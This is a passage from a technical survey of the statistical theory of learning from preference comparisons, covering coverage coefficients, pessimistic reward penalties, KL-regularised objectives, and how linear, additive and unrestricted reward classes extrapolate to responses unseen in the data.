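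Suppose the fitted reward r̂ has a root-mean-square error of at most β on the data. By the definition of D², its error on any response is at most βD(x, y). The penalised reward r̂ − βD is therefore never above the true reward and at most 2βD below it. Optimising it is ordinary reward maximisation, which avoids FREEHAND's search over both policies and rewards.

The definition needs adjusting for comparison data, because rewards that differ by a constant predict the same labels. One can measure each response's error relative to the reference average and divide by the squared error on data pairs. In the example, D is then 2 for the unseen response (1,1) and 1 for each of the three responses in the data. If β is 0.1, the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from the unseen response and 0.1 from the others.

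A per-response penalty can overstate the error of policies that mix responses. A policy that gives (1,0) and (0,1) equally often has an average penalty of β, but its coefficient C is only 0.5 because errors on the two responses partly cancel. A policy that reproduces the data also has a penalty of β, although its C is zero. A per-response penalty therefore loses FREEHAND's guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference.

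### Fast rates with KL regularisation

The sharpest results for D² are for objectives that include a divergence from the data policy. In the reverse-KL objective, the learner maximises the average reward minus KL(π‖π_ref)/η, where π_ref is the policy that produced the data and a larger η means weaker regularisation. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr*). A small error in the reward shifts the policy slightly, and because the objective is flat near its optimum, this shift lowers the objective by only the order of the error squared. Squared errors fall as 1/N, so a sample size of order 1/ε can suffice.

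Turning this into a single-policy guarantee takes some care. The loss is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some policy between the optimal one and the learned one, and in general the data may not cover that intermediate policy. Zhao and colleagues show that pessimism solves the problem. When the fitted reward is never too high, moving from the optimal policy towards the learned one takes probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates. The mean squared error is therefore greatest at the optimal policy, where it is at most 4β² times the average of D². The number of samples required is of order

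N ≈ η · D²_π* · log|G| / ε,

where D²_π* is the average of D² under the optimal regularised policy and log|G| stands for the logarithm of the covering number. Halving the loss takes twice as many samples instead of four times as many. The advantage disappears as η grows, and the group's lower bound returns to 1/ε² when regularisation is weak.

Forward KL reverses the two policies in the divergence, so the penalty is KL(π_ref‖π)/η and falls mainly on policies that abandon responses common in the data. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove the first 1/ε guarantee for this objective, again with numerical rewards and the penalty βD. The argument about intermediate policies fails here, and a different proof bounds the loss by

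2η · E_π*[(π*/π_ref)(r* − r̃)²],

where r̃ is the penalised reward. The extra factor π*/π_ref carries through to the result, which requires about η · R · D²_π* · log|G| / ε samples, with R the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the data. A reward class that extrapolates well keeps D² small but does nothing about R. Whether the product is necessary remains open, since the lower bound in the paper covers only data policies that choose uniformly.

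The earlier paper extends the analysis to preference data, with Bradley-Terry labels on two responses to the same prompt. It obtains similar 1/ε rates, with a version of D² adapted to comparisons.

That paper also proves a result with no coverage factor for regularisers based on a strongly convex function, such as the chi-squared divergence, which penalises high density ratios more heavily than KL. In simulations with 100 actions and 20 features, poorer coverage left a lasting gap in performance under reverse KL, but under chi-squared regularisation the gap nearly closed as the sample grew. No coverage factor is needed because the regulariser keeps both the learned policy and the optimum it is compared with close to the data. The result does not guarantee a small loss relative to a target policy whose responses are absent from the data.

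### Why D² and the density ratio do not bound each other

Let R be the largest density ratio between the target policy and μ₀. The argument that bounds C by √R also bounds the mean-square measure by R if the reference is μ₁. The average pointwise divergence has no such bound.

When rewards are numerical, the class is unrestricted and the target policy equals the data policy, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, but the average of D² is the number of prompt-response pairs. D² for a pair with probability p is 1/p, and averaging over the target policy weights it by p, so each pair contributes exactly 1. With 1,000 prompts and 50 possible responses to each, the average is 50,000. No single reward function has errors this large everywhere, because putting all of a fixed amount of squared error on the data on one pair leaves none for the others. The pointwise measure puts all of it on each pair in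 turn and averages the results.

In general, the average of D² for an unrestricted class is at most MR, where M is the number of pairs. When R is close to 1, both D² and log|G| are of order M, so the forward-KL guarantee requires about M² samples. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a tabular algorithm whose penalty for each pair depends only on how often that pair occurs in the data. This algorithm needs about M samples, which matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Its penalty is smaller because it reflects each pair's own sampling error, whereas βD allows for the whole table's error falling on one pair.

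A restricted class can reverse the comparison. Both papers include an example with three responses whose features are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The third appears in the data with probability 1/K, and the other two are equally likely. The optimal policy mostly gives the third response, so the density ratio grows in proportion to K. D² for that response is 4/(1 + 3/K), which stays below 4 because the other two responses determine both weights. As K goes to infinity, the density ratio becomes infinite while the class-dependent measures stay finite, as in the running example.

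### Other ways to use the class

Lee and colleagues restrict which policies need coverage, rather than restricting the errors. Their bound for the greedy policy uses a class-restricted form of all-policy coverage, which counts only responses that score highest under some reward in the class. The bound relies on centred errors, which average zero over the data for each prompt. If a response has probability p, a centred error with root-mean-square size γ can be at most γ√(1/p − 1) on that response, because the errors on the other responses must balance it. The greedy policy loses at most twice this amount, since the estimated reward may be too high for the response it chooses and too low for the best one.

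In the running example, the linear class can rank (1,1) first, so the required coverage is infinite. If the class allowed summaries only to lower the reward, the first choice would always be (0,0) or (1,0), each with probability 1/3, and the bound would be 2√2 · γ, or about 2.8γ. This restriction makes the bound finite by excluding (1,1) as a first choice. The measure does not account for extrapolation from other responses, which made C finite for (1,1).

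The eluder dimension measures how many informative comparisons are available to an algorithm that can choose which comparisons people label. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of comparisons in which each one is still in doubt given those before it. A comparison is in doubt at scale α if two rewards in the class have a total squared disagreement of at most α² on the earlier comparisons but disagree by more than α on the new one. Like D², the eluder dimension compares disagreement at one point with disagreement on other data, but here the data grow with each query. For linear rewards, the dimension is about the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

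*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed set of unlabelled trajectories and requests preference labels one pair at a time. In its bound, the error from K labels is of order √(κ d_E log(K|G|)/K), apart from a factor for the length of the task, where d_E is the eluder dimension of differences in total reward between two trajectories. This term has no coverage ratio because the analysed algorithm picks the two policies whose relative value is most uncertain and compares trajectories from them. A separate term, which does include a mean-square coverage ratio, accounts for the error in estimating policy values from the unlabelled trajectories. With ten queries per task on ten simulated robot tasks, the practical version reached an average normalised score of 65.3, against 57.0 for the best alternative. The bound is of little use when the comparisons are already fixed, because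 the labels in an existing dataset may all be for pairs whose ranking was never in doubt.

Bayesian concentrability uses averages over a posterior distribution of plausible models instead of the worst case over the class. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) defines it for models of an environment with numerical rewards, as the average squared error on the target policy divided by the average squared error on the data. This is a weighted average of the individual models' ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest one. It can be finite even when the largest is infinite, if one plausible model matches the data perfectly but is wrong elsewhere, while another has some error on the data.

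The same calculation for rewards gives a reason to be cautious about a finite coefficient. In the running example, suppose 90% of the posterior is on a linear reward with both weights off by 0.1, and 10% is on r* − ab, which agrees with r* on all the data. The average squared errors are 0.118 on target pairs and 0.004 on data pairs, a ratio of about 30. If more data reduce the error in the weights to 0.01, the average on target pairs falls only to about 0.100, and the ratio rises to about 2,500. The coefficient stays finite, but the average squared error on target pairs never falls below the 0.1 contributed by r* − ab, which the data cannot rule out.

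The guarantee of Ni and colleagues requires the data to cover the policy that is optimal under the posterior as well as the truly optimal policy. Part of their method's advantage comes from adapting after deployment. In their two-armed bandit, the data contain only one arm. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the other arm and keeps using it if it gives higher reward, while a sufficiently pessimistic policy never tries it. Adapting this way requires observing rewards during deployment, which a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons usually cannot do.

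## Linear rewards and unrestricted rewards

In a linear reward class, a few shared weights determine the rewards of all responses, while in an unrestricted class each response's reward can vary independently. The coefficient C has an exact formula in both cases. For linear rewards, it depends on which feature directions the comparisons cover, and for unrestricted rewards, on how often each response appears.

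### The linear coefficient

A linear reward class contains the rewards r(y) = w·φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of d known features and w is a list of weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyse this class with φ fixed in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. For a language model, φ is usually the pre-trained network with its last layer removed.

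In the notation of the previous sections, an error u in the weights gives a shortfall of −u·v and a squared data error of uᵀΣu. Here v is the mean feature gap between the target and the reference, and Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the feature gaps z of compared pairs. When Σ is invertible, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

−u·v = −(Σ^(1/2)u)·(Σ^(−1/2)v) ≤ √(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = ‖g‖ · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

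and therefore C ≤ √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). This bound is the inverse-covariance norm of v. It weights each component of v by how little the compared responses differ in that direction, so a small gap in a barely explored direction can count for more than a large gap in a well-explored one.

The two sides are equal when u is a negative multiple of Σ⁻¹v. The size of u cancels from the ratio, so the bound is exact if the weights can move slightly from their true values in that direction. If the true weights lie strictly inside the permitted region, they can do so for every target policy.

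C can be smaller when the true weights lie at the edge of the region. In the running example, the worst error lowers the weights on both attributes. Suppose the class permits only nonnegative weights. If both true weights are zero, no candidate can underrate the target, and C is 0 instead of 2. If only the weight on a is zero, C is 1. A learner cannot make use of these smaller values because it does not know the true weights. The norm, like D², does not depend on them.

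### Directions that the data leave open

The coefficient is finite whenever v is a weighted sum of feature gaps that occur in the data. The error on the target is then the same weighted sum of errors on those gaps. In the running example,

(1,1) − (0,0) = [(1,0) − (0,0)] + [(0,1) − (0,0)],

so a linear reward that is correct about both gaps on the right must also be correct about the unseen response. With d features, d independent gaps are enough to cover every response, even if there are billions.

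If v is not such a sum, some weight error u satisfies u·z = 0 for every gap in the data but u·v ≠ 0. Moving the weights along u changes the target's value without changing the prediction for any label. C is then infinite if the class lets the weights move in the direction that lowers the target.

Suppose the running example gains a third attribute, whether the response includes a warning. If no response in the data has a warning, the comparisons contain no information about its weight, and C is infinite for a target policy that adds warnings. The same is true if every response in the data has a warning and the target omits it. But if the data and the target both always include one, the attribute cancels from v and doesn't make C infinite.

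Attributes that always occur together cause a similar problem. If people compare only (0,0) and (1,1), their choices reveal the sum of the two weights. The sum is enough for a target that gives (1,1), but not for one that gives (1,0).

Comparisons cover fewer directions than numerical rewards do. In the three-response example from Zhao and colleagues, numerical rewards for (1,0) and (0,1) determine both weights. Comparing these two responses gives only the difference w₁ − w₂, but the reward of the third response, (1,1), exceeds that of (1,0) by w₂. C is therefore infinite if the third response is missing from the data. The running example avoids this because (0,0) supplies a baseline. Song and colleagues define linear coverage using the average of φφᵀ over single responses. That matrix is invertible even when only the first two responses appear, so a coverage check for comparisons has to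 use feature gaps.

Because v depends only on mean features, a policy can also be covered when its feature differences from the data cancel on average. A policy that gives (1,1) a third of the time and (0,0) otherwise has the same mean features as the data, so its C is 0 even though its density ratio is infinite. Under any linear reward it has the same value as the data, so this kind of coverage does not identify an improvement.

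Song and colleagues tested extrapolation in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, whose features spanned all 16 dimensions, and left the best response out of the data. They trained some policies by reinforcement learning against a fitted reward and others by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods raised the probability of the unseen best response and lowered that of preferred responses in the data.

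In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own independent reward, and the comparisons covered only half of the responses. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen responses, although the labels contained no information about their quality. The true reward in the first simulation was linear by construction, so that simulation confirms that the algebra works in the linear case but is not evidence that human preferences are linear in a language model's features.

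### A pessimistic algorithm for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues fit the weights by maximum likelihood and then consider all weights within a distance t of the estimate ŵ, measuring distance by √((w − ŵ)ᵀΣ(w − ŵ)). These weights form an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that the data explore least. The lowest value of a policy over the ellipsoid has a closed form,

v·ŵ − t√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where v now belongs to whichever policy the algorithm is evaluating. FREEHAND has to search for the least favourable reward, but here a formula supplies it, and only the search over policies remains.

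Setting t to the estimation error gives a loss, relative to the target policy, of at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N)) · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where 1/γ has the role of the link constant κ. The number of features replaces log|G|, and the inverse-covariance norm replaces C. Here Σ is the average over the recorded pairs instead of the distribution behind them. Zhan and colleagues show that their proof also works with recorded pairs. The Cauchy-Schwarz step above then recovers the linear guarantee from theirs, up to logarithmic factors.

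If Σ is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple λ of the identity matrix to it and widen the ellipsoid to compensate. This adds λB² to the squared estimation error, where B is the largest permitted length of the weight vector. The added multiple of the identity provides no information about directions without data. If v has a component of length q in such a direction, the norm is at least q/√λ and the estimation error is at least of order B√λ. The bound is their product, so it remains at least of order Bq for every λ, however many comparisons people supply. The limit on the weights keeps the possible loss finite, as the error modulus does for other classes with an infinite C.

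The choice of reference also matters here. In an example from the same paper, two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0). Without a reference, the norm for the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, but subtracting the second response's features keeps it at or below 1. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

The norm can also guide data collection. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair whose feature gap has the largest inverse-covariance norm. In the running example, that pair is (1,1) and (0,0).

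Their lower bound shows that the guarantee is close to the best possible. With more than six features and enough data, there is a feature map for which every algorithm loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/N) on some problem whose norm is at most Λ. Pessimism is still needed when the reward class is linear. They construct a linear problem with four responses in which greedy optimisation of the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one, while the pessimistic algorithm's loss falls as 1/√N.

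### Unrestricted rewards and the chi-squared divergence

An unrestricted class is a linear class with a separate feature for each response. Zhu and colleagues note that Σ is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose nodes are responses and whose edges are comparisons. This matrix is never invertible, because adding a constant to every reward changes no comparison, but subtracting the reference cancels the constant. Coverage then requires a chain of comparisons linking every response that the target gives to the reference responses.

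Two responses can be linked through a third without being compared directly. Suppose half the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the other half between responses 2 and 3. If r underrates response 1 by 1 relative to response 3, the error can be split evenly between the two links. The data error is then ½, so C is 2 for a policy that gives response 1 when the reference gives response 3.

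A simpler formula holds when both sides of each comparison and the reference are independent draws from one distribution μ. The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so

‖g‖² = 2 Var_μ(g).

The shortfall is E_μ[g] − E_π[g], which equals −E_μ[(π/μ − 1)g]. Since π/μ − 1 averages zero under μ, subtracting the mean of g does not change this expression. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

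s(g) ≤ √E_μ[(π/μ − 1)²] · √Var_μ(g) = √χ²(π, μ) · ‖g‖/√2,

where χ²(π, μ) = Σ (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y) is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the data. Equality holds when g is a negative multiple of π/μ − 1, so

C² = χ²(π, μ)/2.

With several prompts, χ² is the average of the divergences for the individual prompts.

The identity requires the class to contain the reward that attains equality, or at least a version of it arbitrarily close to r*. If small perturbations of r* in every direction stay in the class, the identity holds for every target policy. For a finite set of responses and unrestricted rewards between 0 and r_max, this condition holds when every true reward lies strictly between those limits. If the target always gives the same response, the worst candidate is r* with a lower reward for that response, up to a constant shift. The identity then holds as long as the true reward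 for that response is above zero.

Expanding the square gives χ² = E_π[π/μ] − 1. The divergence therefore depends on the average density ratio under the target policy, which cannot exceed the largest ratio R. It follows that

C ≤ √((R − 1)/2),

with equality when the target always gives one response. This is smaller than the earlier bound of √R by a factor of more than √2.

The average can be far below the maximum. For example, a response might have probability one in a million in the data and one in a thousand under the target, with the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. Then R is 1,000 but χ² is about 1, and C is about 0.7, while √R gives a bound of 31.6. Even a large error on the poorly covered response barely changes the target's average reward, because the target produces that response so rarely.

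Even with averaging, C can be very large for long responses. If tokens were independent, 1 + χ² for a response would be the product of the values for its tokens. With a χ² divergence of 0.05 per token, this product is about 4 × 10¹⁰ over 500 tokens, and C is about 140,000.

### One per cent of the data

In the running example, the unrestricted coefficient is infinite because (1,1) never appears. Now suppose (1,1) has probability 0.01 in the data and the other three responses have probability 0.33 each. The target still always gives (1,1), and the reference is again the data distribution.

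For linear rewards, each attribute has mean 0.34, variance 0.2244 and covariance −0.1056 with the other. Doubling the last two gives

Σ = [[0.4488, −0.2112], [−0.2112, 0.4488]] and v = (0.66, 0.66).

The squared norm is 2 × 0.66²/(0.4488 − 0.2112) = 3.67, so C is about 1.91. For unrestricted rewards, χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and C = √49.5, or about 7.04.

An unrestricted reward can underrate (1,1) by 1 and rate everything else correctly. Only about 2% of comparisons pair (1,1) with a different response, so the data error is just 0.14. A linear reward cannot confine its error to (1,1). For example, lowering both weights by 1 underrates (1,1) by 2, but it also underrates (1,0) and (0,1) by 1 each, and these two responses make up two-thirds of the data.

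The number of comparisons needed grows with C², so the unrestricted class needs about 13.5 times as many as the linear class (49.5/3.67) before class size is counted. Counting class size raises the factor to about 20, because four unrestricted rewards have three free parameters after removing the constant, while the linear class has two. With thousands of responses and a few features, the difference in class size would be much larger.

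The next table varies the probability p of (1,1), dividing the remaining probability equally among the other responses. The last column is the ratio of the two squared coefficients, which equals 1 + 1/(8p).

| Probability of (1,1) | Linear C | Unrestricted C | √R | Extra data for the unrestricted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1.22 | 2 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 1.91 | 7.04 | 10 | 13.5 times |
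| 0.01% | 2.00 | 70.7 | 100 | 1,251 times |
| 0 | 2 | infinite | infinite | no amount suffices |

The linear coefficient hardly changes as (1,1) disappears, because almost all the information about its reward comes from the other responses.

The factor of 13.5 is also the ratio of the total variance of π/μ − 1 to the variance explained by a linear regression on the features. The derivation of the chi-squared identity works for linear rewards too, except that g must be a linear function of the features. The shortfall then depends only on the part of π/μ − 1 that the regression can reproduce. The linear C² is half the variance of that part, and the unrestricted C² is half the total variance. In the example, the total variance is 99 and the attributes explain 7.33 of it, or 7.4%. Restricting the reward class therefore reduces C² most when the rewards in the class cannot approximate the density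 ratio.

### A lower bound in the density ratio

The chi-squared identity describes a coefficient, and an upper bound that contains it might still be pessimistic about what the best algorithm can do. Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues rules this out for unrestricted rewards. Over all problems in which the largest density ratio between the target's trajectories and the data's is at most R, every algorithm has an expected loss of at least a constant times

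min{R − 1, √((R − 1)/N)}

on some problem.

For R of 2 or more, the proof uses only two trajectories, A and B. Each trajectory in the data is A with probability 1/R and B otherwise. B has a reward of ½, and A has a reward of either ½ + x or ½ − x. The best policy always follows A in the first case and always follows B in the second. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to at least x.

Only comparisons between A and B help distinguish the two cases, and they make up at most a fraction 2/R of the data. Each provides information of order x², so a dataset of N comparisons provides at most order Nx²/R in total. If x is about √(R/N), this is too little to identify the right case reliably, and the expected loss is of order x.

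The argument needs only two reward functions, so the bound does not require a large class. The class must be able to raise or lower the rare trajectory's reward without noticeably changing the reward of any other trajectory. In the two-trajectory problem, the chi-squared divergence is exactly R − 1, and FREEHAND's upper bound depends on R and N in the same way as the lower bound. The linear class in the running example cannot change the reward of (1,1) alone, so the construction does not work there and the theorem does not contradict the value of 2 for an unseen response.

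### Training a policy without a reward model

Policies can have the same freedom on unseen responses as unrestricted rewards. In DPO, the policy defines an implicit reward, (1/η) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a function of the prompt, where π_ref is the starting model and 1/η is the weight of the KL penalty. Training chooses the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. Song and colleagues call DPO and similar methods "offline contrastive" and compare them with online reinforcement learning, which fits a reward model first. The second approach is "online" because training draws new responses from the current policy, but nobody labels them, so both approaches use the same fixed comparisons.

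The paper evaluates policies by the reverse-KL objective from the previous section and assumes that the comparisons come from π_ref. Its global coverage condition requires a bound on π/π_ref for every possible policy, which means that π_ref must give every response at least some minimum probability. Its partial coverage condition requires a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

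DPO can fail without global coverage even if it fits the labels perfectly. Suppose there are three responses, π_ref gives each of the first two half the time, and their true rewards are equal. A policy that gives the first two 45% of the time each and the third 10% of the time predicts the labels exactly as well as π_ref does. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of compared responses, so it does not determine how much probability goes to the third. Since π_ref never gives the third response, this policy's KL divergence from π_ref is infinite and its objective value is minus infinity.

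The divergence is infinite because π_ref gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax output does not produce. If that probability were one in a million, the divergence would be about 1.06. But the labels would still provide almost no information about whether the third response should have probability 10%.

Online reinforcement learning avoids the failure because it calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. The optimised policy must score at least as well on the fitted objective as π_ref, whose KL penalty is zero. If fitted rewards have a range of at most W, the optimised policy can gain at most W in reward over π_ref, so its KL divergence is at most ηW. In the example, the optimised policy never gives the third response.

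If ε is the mean squared error of the reward on the data, the loss is at most of order C_glo√ε for DPO under global coverage and C_KL√ε for online reinforcement learning under partial coverage, where C_glo and C_KL are the largest density ratios that the two conditions allow. These constants appear without a square root because neither method is pessimistic, so the proof has to bound the reward error on both the optimal policy's responses and the learned policy's responses by the error on the data distribution.

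The failure of DPO requires a policy class that can move probability to unseen responses without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. Policies that depend on a few features may be unable to do this, which is how DPO could extrapolate in the first simulation. The positive result for reinforcement learning requires rewards that are bounded and accurate on the data, but they need no particular structure. It cannot guarantee good performance relative to a policy whose responses π_ref never gives, because such a policy has an infinite KL penalty.

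Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, which is DPO with an added KL penalty on newly generated, unlabelled responses. In the summarisation experiments described earlier, it raised the larger model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. This fits the theory, although full reinforcement learning still had a higher win rate.

Partial coverage can still be expensive, because a policy with a modest KL divergence may have an enormous density ratio on a rare response. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that exact solutions of the regularised objective are better behaved. Such a policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(ηr), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its density ratio always lies between e^(−η) and e^η. Data that cover π_ref therefore cover every policy the algorithm might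 choose, and maximum likelihood without pessimism needs about

6η · e^(2η+1) · C_ref · log(|G|/δ)/ε

comparisons for a loss of ε. Here C_ref is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair of responses under π_ref and in the data, and equals 1 if the data follow π_ref. The proof assumes a finite class that contains the true reward, but the rewards need not share any features.

The exponential factor limits what this result achieves. The product of the first two terms rises from about 120 when η = 1 to about 8 × 10¹⁰ when η = 10. Competing with a distant target policy on reward alone requires a large η, because the target's penalty is its KL divergence divided by η. The result is therefore compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty is too weak to replace pessimism.

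### The cost of a fixed dataset

The methods above all learn from one set of labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate what an algorithm loses by not collecting more. Their coverage measure, C_cov, is the linear mean-square measure from the previous section, with both responses in each target pair drawn from the target policy and both in each data pair from a base policy.

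Their lower bound applies to every method that uses only comparisons of responses from the base policy. It says that the expected KL divergence of the learned policy from the target is, in the worst case, at least a constant times

min{C_cov/N, 1/d²},

where d is the number of responses and C_cov is the worst coverage among base policies within a given distance of the target. If the sum of the absolute differences between their weights can be as large as ρ, C_cov is of order e^ρ. The hard case is a target that gives all responses about equally often and a base policy that strongly favours one of them. When ρ is 5, the favoured response is about 148 times as likely as each of the others, so most comparisons pair it with itself and reveal nothing.

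If new labels can be collected during training, poor coverage need not slow every stage of learning. Each round of the on-policy version of DPO collects comparisons of responses from the latest policy. The first round still needs about C_cov comparisons, but the policy it produces is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better. To reduce the error in the weights to ε, offline learning needs on the order of C_cov/ε² comparisons, whereas on-policy learning needs about the larger of ρ²/ε² and C_cov · log(ρ/ε). For C_cov = 1,000, ρ = 5 and ε = 0.1, offline learning needs 100,000 comparisons and on-policy learning needs about 3,900, ignoring constants and other factors.

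The offline lower bound uses a separate feature for each response, so it concerns unrestricted rewards, as does Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues. The on-policy upper bound allows any fixed features, and Kim and colleagues note that C_cov can then be much smaller than the largest density ratio. When it is, a fixed dataset may be adequate if the features capture what people prefer.

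## Rewards that add up nonlinear effects of separate attributes

Linear rewards extrapolate well because all responses share a few weights, but each attribute must then have a constant effect. People may prefer a medium-length answer to both a short one and a long one, and no single weight on length can reproduce that order. An additive reward class allows such curved effects. Its rewards have the form

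r(y) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k),

where x₁ to x_k are attributes of the response y and each f_i is an arbitrary function. An x_i can also be a group of attributes, and f_i can then include any interaction within the group. The class excludes only interactions between groups.

Suppose responses are short, medium or long and have no source, one source or several. The data contain short answers with each number of sources, and medium and long answers without sources. That is five of the nine combinations. An additive reward satisfies

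r(medium, one) = r(medium, none) + r(short, one) − r(short, none),

and similar equations give the other three missing combinations. If the five observed combinations are equally common and the data serve as the reference, C is √7, or about 2.65, for a target policy that always gives any one of the missing four.

A linear reward that codes both attributes as 0, 1 and 2 has a C of only 0.76 for (medium, one), because it also uses the long answers to estimate the effect of medium length. Its coefficient would stay finite even if the data had no medium answers, whereas the additive reward's would be infinite.

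The additive class is still far smaller than the unrestricted one. With ten attributes of five values each, it has 40 free parameters after removing the constant, while an unrestricted reward has almost 9.8 million.

### The theorem of Dong and Ma

The main result on additive classes comes from Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. It concerns ordinary regression, where each training example has a numerical label. For a data distribution P and a target distribution Q, they define

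τ = sup E_Q[(r − r′)²] / E_P[(r − r′)²],

where the supremum runs over pairs of functions in the class. This is the mean-square measure of coverage, applied to single responses instead of pairs. For two attributes with finitely many values, they prove that

τ ≤ 2M/λ₂.

Here M is the largest ratio of the target's probability to the data's probability for any single attribute value. The ratio for combinations of values does not appear, so that ratio can be infinite.

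The other quantity, λ₂, measures how close the attributes are to independent in the data. It equals 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest correlation between a function of the first attribute and a function of the second, so independent attributes give λ₂ = 1. If we draw a point for every value of each attribute and a line between two values whenever they occur together in the data, λ₂ is positive exactly when the lines connect all the points into a single network. For two attributes with 100 values each, 199 of the 10,000 combinations can be enough to make λ₂ positive.

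The proof compares the whole error function with its parts. Adding a constant to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves the reward unchanged, so one can choose the constant that gives both parts the same average under P. Then

E_P[(f₁ + f₂)²] ≥ λ₂(E_P[f₁²] + E_P[f₂²]),

because the two parts can cancel only as far as their correlation permits. On the target,

E_Q[(f₁ + f₂)²] ≤ 2(E_Q[f₁²] + E_Q[f₂²]) ≤ 2M(E_P[f₁²] + E_P[f₂²]).

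The last step changes the distribution of one attribute at a time, so only M appears. Dividing the second line by the first gives the theorem. For k attributes, the 2 becomes k, and a corresponding eigenvalue replaces λ₂.

For real-valued attributes, the theorem assumes that every pair of attributes is jointly Gaussian and that each attribute has the same distribution in the data and on the target. The bound is k/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the attributes' correlation matrix. Linear rewards have a bound of order 1/λ_min under the same conditions, so the bound for arbitrary curves is little larger than the bound for straight lines. This is because the curved effects of correlated Gaussian attributes are less correlated than the linear effects, which makes them easier to separate. If two attributes have correlation 0.9, the quadratic parts of their effects have correlation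 0.81 and the cubic parts 0.73.

Dong and Ma also cover two groups of Gaussian attributes, where attributes can interact freely within each group. Each group's joint distribution must then be the same in the data and the target. The proof does not extend to three or more Gaussian groups. With discrete attributes, one can treat each group as a single attribute whose values are combinations of the original attributes' values, and the bound for k attributes applies.

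A simulation compared a sum of two small neural networks with a single network that received both groups of attributes. The two models had almost the same loss on the data distribution, 0.00100 and 0.00105. On the target distribution, the additive model's loss was 0.00118 and the single network's was 0.01235. The true function was additive by construction, so the result shows the benefit of restricting the model to additive functions when that restriction is correct.

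### From single responses to comparisons

The theorem does not mention comparisons, but a bound on the pairwise coefficient C follows from it. The derivation assumes that both sides of each comparison and the reference are independent draws from the data distribution μ. Subtract from the error function g its average under μ. The result, g̃, is still additive, and

s(g)² = (E_π[g̃])² ≤ E_π[g̃²] ≤ τ · E_μ[g̃²] = τ‖g‖²/2.

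The last equality holds because the squared data error is twice the variance of g. Therefore C ≤ √(τ/2). In the running example, M is 3 and ρ is ½, so τ is at most 12 and C is at most 2.45. The exact value of C is 2.

Because C lets errors cancel, a direct argument gives a tighter bound. Let χᵢ² be the chi-squared divergence of the target from the data for attribute i alone, and let λ be the largest number for which the variance of f₁ + … + f_k is always at least λ times the sum of the separate variances. The shortfall is a sum of one term per attribute, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to these terms gives

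C² ≤ (χ₁² + … + χ_k²)/(2λ).

In the running example, each divergence is 2 and λ is ½, so the bound is exactly 4.

The divergences for separate attributes add up for these rewards but multiply for unrestricted ones. Suppose there are 20 yes/no attributes. In the data, they are independent and each is yes with probability ½, while the target always sets all of them to yes. Each χᵢ² is 1 and λ is 1, so C is √10, or about 3.2. For unrestricted rewards, 1 + χ² is 2²⁰ and C is about 724. The number of comparisons needed depends on C², so adding the divergences instead of multiplying them reduces that number by a factor of more than 50,000, before counting the difference in class size.

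### Attributes that move together

Data can contain every value of every attribute and still leave an additive reward undetermined. Suppose short and medium answers have either no source or one, while long answers always have several. Adding 5 to the effect of being long and subtracting 5 from the effect of having several sources leaves the reward of every response in the data unchanged, but raises the reward of a long answer without sources by 5. The opposite change lowers it by 5, so C is infinite for a target that gives such answers.

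A few exceptions to the pattern make C finite but may leave it large. Suppose each of the two attributes in the running example is present in half of the responses, and the two match in 98% of responses. The types (1,0) and (0,1) then have probability 1% each. For a target that always gives (1,0), C is 5 for additive rewards and 7.04 for unrestricted rewards. If the attributes were independent, C for additive rewards would be 1, and reaching a given accuracy would take one twenty-fifth as many comparisons.

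How responses are paired also matters. If people only compare answers of equal length, the effect of length cancels in every comparison, even if the dataset contains every length in combination with all values of the other attributes.

When the data contain all combinations but some are rare, the complexity of each part becomes important. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study sums of a simple function of one attribute and a complex function of another, fitted by least squares. Their starting point is the bound

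target error ≤ 2(ν_joint · e_simple + ν_complex · e_total),

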